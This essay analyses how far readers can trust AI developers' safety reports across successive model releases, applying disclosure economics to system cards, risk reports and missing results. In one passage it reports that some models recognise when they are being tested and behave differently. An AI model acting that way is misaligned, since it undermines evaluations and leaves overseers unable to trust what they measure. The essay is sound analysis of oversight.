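# Credibility of safety disclosures across successive AI model releases

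## What developers publish with each model, and what would make it believable

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety reports alongside many of their new models. Each report describes what the company tested for, what it found and which protections it added before release. The companies have also promised to keep reporting, and some governments now require it. Nearly everything in these reports comes from the developer, which benefits if readers like the results. A reader, meaning anyone who acts on a safety report (a regulator, a customer, an investor, an outside researcher), has to decide how much of it to believe, and has to decide again when the next model arrives, sometimes within weeks. The reader also has to decide whether to trust the developer's disclosure policy, which is the rule, stated in advance, for what it will publish about each model and when.

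### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. It covers the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, its skill at hacking and at AI research, how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how it behaves as an agent, operating software by itself over many steps. It reports some unflattering findings, including that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of agent tests, which Anthropic ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has further chapters on health advice, on false statements and on whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written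 reasoning. It also includes results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

A system card describes a model at launch. OpenAI itself made this distinction when it opened a web page for continuing test results, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Developers record later changes in a change log, such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), or in a supplement. For GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card.

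The safety framework is the developer's standing document on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then strengthened its protections and, as it had announced before the launch, at first gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, the company judged that the model has the capabilities it associates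 with making known chemical and biological weapons but lacks those it associates with new ones, and it chose the biological safeguards to match. In both cases the developer ran most of the tests, judged the result against a threshold it had written, and chose the response.

Periodic risk reports are newer and wider in scope. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the whole company, including models used only internally, and covers security and safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The report rates the overall risk for each category of catastrophe, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. System cards then rely on these ratings. The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to the August edition for the claim that catastrophic harm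 from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is unlikely.

People inside and outside the company use these documents to make decisions. OpenAI uses the evaluations in its cards as one input when it decides whether to deploy a model, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Customers decide whether to build on the model, investors price the risk of an accident, and legislators judge whether voluntary reporting is enough. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) adds researchers, who need to know whether a reported gain is real. The same paper counts roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, with the system cards averaging about 30,700, so most readers probably rely on the summary or on someone else's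 reading.

### How publishing became expected

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short sheet on what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The idea became a political promise in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, many of the same developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which center on safety frameworks. By 2026 the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act had made parts of this practice legally mandatory.

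*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator means that the scorers found no public evidence, and a company may have secured its systems well without disclosing it. This caveat does not apply to the reporting commitment, because there the companies had promised to publish. Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations. Voluntary commitments like these get documents published, but companies most reliably include the information that helps sales. The White House had set up no mechanism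 to monitor compliance with any of the commitments.

### Is it true, is it complete, and will the next one follow the same rule?

These are separate questions, and a report can pass on one and fail on another.

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk may well have been very low, but a reader who accepted that rating was relying on Anthropic's judgement for the part that the published argument did not support.

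A report can be accurate in every line and still mislead by what it leaves out. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads such documents closely, complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) that Google had switched between two older models as the point of comparison from one measure to the next, so that Argon always won. Such a comparison can mislead even if every number in it is right. Anthropic disclosed a more serious gap in August 2026. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the filters had been missing from those chats for eleven months, and it downgraded a verdict from its own February report, which had listed such filters among its protections. The correction is to the August report's credit, but it also shows how little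 a reader could have learned from the February one.

Some omissions are deliberate and defensible. Anthropic redacted passages from its 2025 pilot risk report that it thought would help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets. It showed the full text to METR, an outside organization, and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

Checking the present report cannot show whether the next one will follow the same rule. Small changes in the wording of a promise matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first restated an earlier promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first round of corrections, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the original. The correction was honest, but it left Anthropic to decide which models count as frontier models.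 OpenAI kept a smaller promise to publish the details of Astra's testing in a system card at launch, and the card bears the date of the release.

The record is worse across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average score of about 40, down from 58 a year before. Part of that fall must come from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added new companies in 2025. But some of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

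### Why "it is safe" changes nothing

A small worked example makes the difficulty exact. Its numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real company.

A developer releases a series of models, each acceptably safe with probability 60%. Only the developer knows whether a given model is safe, so this is its private information. Readers know only the 60%, which is their prior belief, held before they learn anything about the particular model. They accept a model, by buying it or allowing it onto the market, only if they are at least 80% sure it is safe, so at 60% they refuse. The 80% threshold suits a reader for whom accepting an unsafe model does four times as much harm as accepting a safe one does good.

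The example assumes that the developer knows the truth, but real developers may not, because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi expects later versions to recognise tests always, unless OpenAI changes course. If the developer's own knowledge is unreliable, its reports are worth less than the example suggests.

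Suppose a developer announces that its model is safe. Readers cannot check the claim, and the developer gives up nothing by making it and faces no penalty or loss of trust if it is false. Economists call such a claim cheap talk. If the developer also wants the model accepted just as much when it is unsafe as when it is safe, the claim gives readers no reason to change their beliefs about the model's safety.

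How believable a safety claim is depends on whether a developer would also make it about an unsafe model. Suppose 60 of 100 releases are safe and 40 are unsafe, and the developer makes the claim for every safe one. Readers' updated belief that a release is safe, after they see the claim, is 60 divided by the total number of releases that carry the claim.

| Unsafe releases that carry the claim | Releases with the claim | Updated belief that the model is safe | Readers' decision |
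| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 40 | 60 | 100% | accept |
| 10 of 40 | 70 | 86% | accept |
| 20 of 40 | 80 | 75% | refuse |
| 40 of 40 | 100 | 60% | refuse |

Neither of the promising outcomes in the top two rows can last. If readers accept whenever they hear the claim, a developer with an unsafe model gains by making it and loses nothing, so developers make it for all 40 unsafe models. Readers who understand this are back at their original 60%, so they refuse.

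The last row is an equilibrium because each side does the best it can given what the other does, and readers' beliefs match the developer's actual behaviour. The top two rows are not, because a developer with an unsafe model could do better by making the claim more often. The third row could last, because readers refuse the model with or without the claim and the developer gains nothing by changing what it says, but no model is accepted there either.

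Better wording does not help. Suppose that some statement, however long or technical, raised readers' confidence that a model was safe to 80%. The developer would then attach it, or another that worked as well, to every release, safe or unsafe. Readers would accept all 100 models and be at least 80% sure that each was safe, although only 60 are. Their confidence would be too high on average, and readers who knew the odds would lose it. The same applies to a 200-page report, so long as a developer with an unsafe model could write the same report just as easily.

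This result is also bad for the developer, because readers reject all hundred of its models, including the sixty that are safe. A developer with a safe model therefore has good reason to want a way to be believed.

A developer can make its safety disclosures believable in two ways. One is verifiable disclosure, a report that the developer can withhold but cannot falsify. If an outside laboratory can rerun a test and get the same number, a developer whose model fails that test cannot report a pass. It can only stay silent, and readers then have to interpret the silence. The other is commitment, a promise that the developer cannot break later, or would lose more than it gained by breaking. A developer might commit to a disclosure policy before it knows how the next model will turn out, when it has no bad result to hide. A company can have either without the other, because verifiability makes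 the contents of a single report hard to fake, while commitment fixes the policy for the whole series of reports.

Real system cards mix verifiable disclosure with cheap talk. A score on a public test that any customer can repeat comes close to verifiable disclosure. OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model", which Campsie and colleagues single out as hard to compare with anything, is much closer to cheap talk. Many of the numbers in between are harder to check than they look. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so a high score may reflect a model that has already seen the questions. Outside access could make some of these claims easier to verify. In November 2026, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety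 agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators work with internal material such as unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems.

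## How to read a safety report, and how to read silence

When a developer could publish a verifiable result but doesn't, readers have to decide what its silence means. Economists concluded in 1981 that people should assume the worst in such cases.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with 60 safe models and 40 unsafe ones in every 100 releases, now has a verifiable safety test. It publishes a pass for each of the 60 safe models, and readers accept them. It publishes no result for the other 40, and readers correctly conclude that those are unsafe. Readers no longer reject all 100 releases, as they did when the developer's claims could not be verified, and nobody has to force the developer to publish anything.

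### Why readers should assume the worst

Most safety results are a matter of degree, so in this example the test produces a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. A model counts as acceptably safe if it scores at least 0.4, which keeps the share of safe models at 60%. The developer now gains whenever readers raise their estimate of the score, because a higher estimate brings more customers or lighter restrictions. All the worked numbers in this section are illustrative.

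Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and readers assume that a silent developer's model has the average score of 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 then does better by publishing. The remaining silent developers have scores between 0 and 0.5, so readers who notice this lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers with scores above 0.25 then publish too. The estimate keeps halving until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

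*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches the same result without the rounds of adjustment. In its example, a seller has a closed box of 0 to 100 apples, knows how many it holds, and cannot lie about the number. If the seller leaves the box unlabeled, a buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

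For the general proof, suppose two sellers' products differ in quality, but both sellers make the same statement and buyers pay one price for either product. That price is lower than buyers would pay for the better product if they knew its quality. But the better product's seller could have stated the exact quality and received the higher price, so the shared statement cannot have been that seller's best choice. Buyers need no past experience with the seller to work this out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a game-theoretic version, in which buyers expect that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

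The argument applies to vague reports as well as missing ones. Grossman's buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller says. If a system card gives only a range for a test result, or says the model stayed below a capability threshold but not how far below, a reader following this rule should assume the worst result in the range, or one just under the threshold. The rule is fair only if the developer had a more exact figure and could have published it with no drawback.

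Grossman's conditions are demanding. The seller must know the quality, buyers must know that the seller knows it, and stating and checking it must cost almost nothing. He contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. When his conditions hold, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. The case for requiring AI developers to publish therefore depends largely on how far AI falls short of these conditions.

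### When publishing is costly

If publishing has a downside, a developer with a mediocre result may stay silent even though readers will think less of it for doing so. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, modeled this in 1983. In the running example, suppose publishing reduces a developer's gain by the equivalent of 0.1 points of score. If developers below some cut-off stay silent, readers estimate their scores at half the cut-off. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains as much from publishing (its score minus 0.1) as from silence (half its score), so the cut-off is 0.2. Developers with scores under 0.2 stay silent, and readers cannot tell a score of 0.19 from a score of zero.

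The expense of writing a safety report is probably the smallest drawback of publishing one. A detailed account of a biological test may help someone misuse the model, and a description of a training method may help a competitor. Anthropic gave both reasons for redacting parts of its pilot risk report.

Outsiders rarely know how large these costs are for a particular developer. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a cost that varies and that only the sender knows. Suppose publication is free for half of developers and costs 0.2 for the other half, so the average is still 0.1. Solving the model's condition for this case shows that developers who can publish for free do so when their score is above 0.14, while the others do so only above 0.34. A reader who sees no result cannot tell whether the developer had a poor score or a decent score and a high publication cost.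 Developers withhold about 24% of results overall instead of 20%, in line with the paper's finding that uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure when costs are low.

The same paper shows that full disclosure can survive moderate costs when very bad outcomes are frequent enough, contrary to the common belief that any cost of disclosure must produce some silence. Readers then think so badly of a silent firm that even a firm with poor news pays to publish it. This may well apply to AI safety, since the worst possible results are catastrophic, but only if readers penalise silence that heavily.

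Bertomeu and colleagues also estimated their model on company managers' earnings forecasts and found that a substantial share of the published forecasts were bad news. A model with one fixed cost of disclosure, known to everyone, rules this out. The finding is a reason to give less credit to unflattering passages in a system card. Anthropic's admission that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than other models is useful and honest. But a developer that hides only its worst results will still publish many that are below average, so one embarrassing number does not show that the developer published the rest.

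### When readers cannot tell whether a test took place

A silent developer may have no result to report, perhaps because it ran out of time before the launch or the test broke. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility is enough to stop the unravelling, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the idea in 1988. A developer without a result cannot prove that it has none, so a developer with a bad result can pretend it never ran the test.

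Let p be the probability that the developer has a result, and suppose that it publishes every score above some cut-off t. A reader who sees nothing has two cases to weigh:

- The developer has no result. This happens with probability 1 − p, and the model's score would average 0.5.
- The developer has a result below t and is hiding it. This happens with probability p × t, and these scores average t/2.

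The reader's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p t]

A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives

p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

which is also what the Jung and Kwon condition, as Bertomeu and colleagues restate it, becomes for a uniform score and free publication. The solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

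| Probability p that the developer has a result | Cut-off t below which it stays silent | Share of silent releases with a withheld result | Chance that a silent release is acceptably safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 6% |

At p = 0.5, a developer withholds any score below 0.41, which covers every unsafe model and a few that just qualify as safe. But most silent developers have no result to publish, so readers should not assume that they are all hiding something. At p = 0.9, a silent developer is less likely to lack a result. A developer with a score of 0.3 therefore publishes it, even though it reveals an unsafe model, because readers would assume something worse if it published nothing.

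The second and third columns of the table show that, as p rises, a silent developer can hide a narrower range of scores but is more likely to be hiding one. The share of all releases with a withheld result barely changes, at 21% for p = 0.5 and 22% for p = 0.9, because the developer withholds a smaller fraction of a larger number of results. So a reader who wants to know how bad a silent developer's model might be should work hardest on estimating p for the specific test. Sometimes the developer provides evidence about p. If it announces that it evaluated the model for biological risk but gives no result, and readers believe the announcement, p is close to 1 and they should read the silence almost as Grossman's buyers would.

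The calculation assumes that whether a test took place is unrelated to how safe the model is. But a company that suspects a bad result can decide not to run the test. Even the untested models would then be worse than average, and Dye's formula would overstate the safety of a silent developer's model.

### Publishing once changes what later silence means

A developer that publishes a test result for one model shows that it has the test, has the staff to run it and is willing to publish the result. Readers will then expect it to have a result from the same test for the next model. If publication raises their estimate of the probability that the developer has a result from 0.5 to 0.9, the developer can afterwards hide only scores below 0.24, where it could previously hide any score below 0.41. Publishing a result therefore sets a precedent even if the developer has promised nothing. A reader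 comparing two successive system cards should look for tests that the second has dropped, and should judge such a gap more severely than the absence of a test that the developer has never reported.

The precedent set by a first disclosure also gives a developer a reason not to make one. In a 2008 model, Eti Einhorn and Amir Ziv found that a firm that discloses voluntarily implicitly commits itself to disclosing again, which makes it more reluctant to disclose in the first place.

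In the running example, suppose the developer will have a result for its next release with probability 0.9, but readers will keep putting that probability at 0.5 unless it publishes now. Their mistake would gain the developer about 0.07 points of score on the next release, because they would be too forgiving if it stayed silent. If the developer cares as much about the next release as about this one, it will publish now only if its score is above about 0.48, rather than the 0.41 that would apply if each release stood alone. It will therefore withhold results for models scoring between 0.41 and 0.48, even though those models are acceptably safe.

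Company executives describe the same worry. In a survey published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, about 400 financial executives, mostly finance chiefs of American companies, said that they disclose voluntarily to make their firms look less risky, and that they try to avoid setting precedents that would be hard to maintain. The same reasoning applies to a developer that releases models every few weeks and has to consider whether it can repeat the same test each time, although investors punish a missed earnings forecast faster than anyone punishes a missing evaluation. If the developer promised in advance to publish every result, good or bad, it would no longer be deciding at each release whether to disclose.

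### Readers who give silence too much credit

All of this assumes that readers think hard about why a developer has said nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If the unravelling argument were right, senders would reveal every number from 2 upwards, and a receiver who saw no number would guess 1.

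Senders revealed the favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones more than the theory predicts. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when they saw no number. Senders forecast these guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on their forecasts. The unravelling therefore failed mainly because receivers were too trusting, and senders responded sensibly to that trust.

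Even a small share of trusting readers can produce a good deal of silence. In the earlier case, where every developer has a result and publishing is free, suppose that half of readers are trusting and treat a silent developer as average, while the other half reason correctly. A developer that cares about readers' average opinion of it then withholds every score below one third. If only a tenth of readers are trusting, it withholds every score below 0.09.

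Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers had no repeated feedback. Readers of system cards are mostly in the same position, because they seldom learn what a withheld score was. When information does come out, it is often months later, as with Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters. A regulator or an insurer that sees many confidential results could learn faster than an ordinary customer.

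In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to partial disclosure by simulating a market for AI systems. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds. In each round, they could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low quality. The researchers varied the number of low-quality systems and whether participants saw each system's accuracy score or no information about its quality. A further group, facing the highest share of low-quality systems, also saw a score for the quality of each system's data.

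Without disclosure, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly over the rounds. Disclosing the accuracy score alone helped participants avoid bad systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. People chose better systems when they delegated, but the score did not make them delegate more often.

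Under full disclosure, participants saw both scores and avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues conclude that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive ones. That is reasonable for consumers choosing a product, but a regulator looking for a rare, catastrophic failure needs the detail that these participants had trouble using.

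The researchers fixed which score participants saw, and the scores were true and available for every system. The result therefore supports giving readers a few comparable numbers, but the experiment did not test what happens when a developer can choose which numbers to give.

### Publishing the best of many tests

Suppose a developer runs several safety tests and publishes only one that the model passed. The published score is accurate, and an outside laboratory that reruns the test will get the same one, but readers can still badly misjudge how safe the model is.

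In the earlier example, 60 of the hundred released models are safe. We now assume that a safe model passes each test independently with probability 90%, and an unsafe one with probability 20%. Readers accept a model if they are at least 80% sure that it is safe. The table shows how sure they should be after seeing one published pass, if they know how many tests the developer ran.

| Tests the developer ran | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | Correct belief after one published pass | Readers' decision |
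| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 87% | accept |
| 3 | 49% | 75% | refuse |
| 5 | 67% | 69% | refuse |
| 10 | 89% | 63% | refuse |

A reader who sees a published pass and assumes the developer ran only one test will be 87% sure the model is safe and will accept it. If the developer ran five tests, that reader will accept almost all of the 60 safe models and about 27 of the 40 unsafe ones. With ten tests, a published pass is hardly more informative than the bare claim "it is safe", which left readers 60% sure.

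The same thing happens when a developer runs one test many times with different settings and reports the most flattering run. For tests of dangerous capabilities, that is the run with the lowest score, in which the model showed the least capability. Choosing the comparison after seeing the results has a similar effect, which is why Mowshowitz objected to the shifting baselines in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. Erlei and colleagues point out that developers can curate model cards and benchmark results selectively, and that they benefit from doing so as long as no enforceable rule prevents it.

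Verification does not solve this problem, because it covers only the tests the developer published, and the problem comes from the ones it didn't. If the developer lists its tests and settings before it has any results, readers can see which results are missing, and the unravelling argument applies to each one separately. Even knowing only how many tests the developer ran would let a reader choose the right row of the table. A reader who has neither the list nor the count should heavily discount a single good result, especially when the developer could easily have run many other tests of the same property.

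### How much developers leave unpublished

The largest count of missing safety results comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The firm found a published safety result specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had such a result at or before launch, so someone deciding on launch day whether to adopt one of the other 848 would have had no published safety result specific to that model. For 813 models, the firm found no safety disclosure at all.

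SemiAnalysis used strict rules for its count. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it required a number or a substantive conclusion about something like harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It gave no credit for general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. It also didn't apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions released with it. That is defensible, since a smaller version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage. A company that tests its flagship and releases ten untested variants with it scores one in eleven. Naming habits also differ between companies, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety.

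Developers may run safety tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis made this point about its own figures, and Chinese developers probably test far more than they publish. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a government registration process that has drawn more than 6,000 filings and whose core requirements include a safety assessment report of over 100 pages. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests.

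Dye's p, the probability that a developer has results, is probably high for the kinds of test that Chinese regulators require, so it is reasonable to suspect that many of the silent developers have them. It is less safe to conclude that those results are bad, because a developer gains little by publishing even good safety scores if few customers ask for them and the regulator already has them.

p is much harder to estimate for dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. It also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Readers cannot tell whether the developers ran such tests privately or never ran them, and either possibility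 is worrying. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so we cannot use its findings to measure the gap between the two countries.

Silence is common outside China too, particularly for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading agents, built mainly in the US and China, based on information available up to the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 23 had no data from third-party testing. Only four had their own system card. Developers often published a card for the underlying model instead, but an agent's tools and memory can introduce risks that tests of the model alone miss.

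The survey also found that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. The general difficulty of publishing cannot explain this, since the same companies publish freely about capabilities. They may have run fewer safety tests, the results may be worse, or their customers may not ask about safety. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but each is a good reason for a buyer to ask about safety before giving such an agent access to a bank account.

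The Foundation Model Transparency Index helps show how much of companies' silence is due to the burden of publishing. It measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is good. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Every company they had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new, and companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If publishing had been very burdensome, a request from a group of academics would hardly have been enough. Much of this information had apparently stayed private because nobody had asked for it in a form that made missing answers visible.

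That pressure did not last. In the 2025 edition, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Some of this decline arose because several companies did not submit a report and the researchers had to search for their disclosures. The five ranked companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. One plausible reason for their high scores is that corporate buyers send suppliers detailed questionnaires and notice when an answer is missing.

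## What a promised reporting rule is worth over several releases

If a developer could bind itself to a disclosure policy, readers would know what each report meant and could accept models they now refuse. Information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, is the study of which reporting rule a sender would choose if it could commit to one. Its central result is that the developer's best rule can leave readers no better off than if the developer had published nothing. As before, the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

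### The rule a developer would choose

In the running example, 60 of every 100 models are safe, and readers accept a model only if they are 80% sure it is safe. When the developer can neither prove its claims nor commit to a reporting rule, readers refuse every model. If it instead commits, before it knows how any model will turn out, to publish "pass" for every safe model and "fail" for every unsafe one, readers accept the 60 safe models.

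The developer can do better with a less informative rule. If it also passes a share x of the 40 unsafe models, a reader who sees a pass believes that the model is safe with probability

60 ÷ (60 + 40x)

The share of passed models that are safe stays at 80% or more as long as x is at most 0.375. So the developer passes all 60 safe models and 15 unsafe ones, and readers accept all 75. No rule can get more models accepted, because at least 80% of the accepted models must be safe, and the 60 safe models are exactly 80% of 75.

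In the table, readers score +1 for each safe model they accept and −4 for each unsafe one, which is why their threshold is 80%.

| Developer's rule | Models accepted | Unsafe models accepted | Readers' net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commitment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full honesty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Developer's best rule | 75 | 15 | 0 |

In the last row, readers know the rule and know that one pass in five belongs to an unsafe model, so they are not deceived. They still accept because, with an 80% chance that the model is safe, the expected benefit just offsets the expected harm. The developer follows the promised rule exactly and receives all the benefit of having promised it.

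*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the result with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of any investigation but can choose which investigation to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of the time. She is certain of innocence when she acquits, but when she convicts, guilt is only as likely as innocence. Similarly, in the last row of the table, a fail is conclusive and a pass is only just persuasive.

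A developer can pass 37.5% of unsafe models without tossing a coin, by choosing a test that such models pass that often and publishing every score accurately. Such a test might make only a modest effort to draw out a dangerous ability. A reader judging a promise therefore needs to know how often an unsafe model would pass the promised test, even if the developer promises to publish all results.

A reader can also get a better rule by setting a stricter standard. If a regulator refused any model less than 95% likely to be safe, the developer's best rule would pass only about 3 of the 40 unsafe models, and the net benefit to readers would rise from 0 to about 47. But the regulator would then have a commitment problem too, because it would have to reject a model that was 90% likely to be safe even though it would judge that model worth accepting.

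### What the promise has to fix

This assumes that the developer chooses its test before it knows the result, and that readers know which test it chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this is realistic. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and companies must submit the design of a drug trial to the regulator in advance. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to every student.

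Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender needs less commitment than it first appears. If readers can see which test the developer chose and the developer cannot falsify the result, the outcome is the same even when the developer is free to withhold the result. This is because readers treat a missing result as a bad one, through the unravelling described earlier. Naming the test is then the useful part of the promise, and promising to publish the result adds little.

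Safety frameworks fix some reporting choices in advance, because the developer writes them before it has the next model's results. A trial registration goes further because it fixes the design of a particular study, and departing from that design makes the study invalid. If a framework's wording is "we will evaluate cyber capabilities", the developer can still choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts after seeing some early scores. These choices are reasonably well fixed in advance for the more closely specified tests, but it is hard to believe that they are for a whole system card.

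### A model line that can turn unsafe

A developer with a series of releases can also be less than fully informative by reporting late. *Beeps* (Ely 2017) studies a sender who watches a situation change over time and sends messages to someone who acts on them. In the leading example, a worker stops to check his email once he thinks a message is likely enough to have arrived, and the sender wants him to keep working. A beep at every arrival interrupts him immediately, but with no beeps he soon grows suspicious and checks. The sender does best by delaying the beep.

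To apply this to AI, suppose that a line of models starts out safe. At each release, including the first, a safe line has a 10% chance of turning unsafe, after which it stays unsafe. Only the developer knows when this happens. Readers accept a release as long as their doubt, the probability they give to the line being unsafe, is at most 20%.

If the developer never reports anything, doubt grows with each release:

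- release 1: 10%
- release 2: 1 − 0.9² = 19%
- release 3: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Readers accept two releases and refuse from the third onwards, even though the line is still safe at that point with probability 73%.

Now suppose the developer commits to reporting every failure exactly two releases late. If the line turns unsafe at release 5, the developer says so at release 7. A reader who has heard nothing by release 7 therefore knows that the line was still safe at release 5. It could have turned unsafe at release 6 or 7, so the reader's doubt is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Doubt stays at 19% at every later release without a report, so readers keep accepting until the report comes. Two releases is the longest delay they will tolerate, because a third would raise their doubt to 27.1%.

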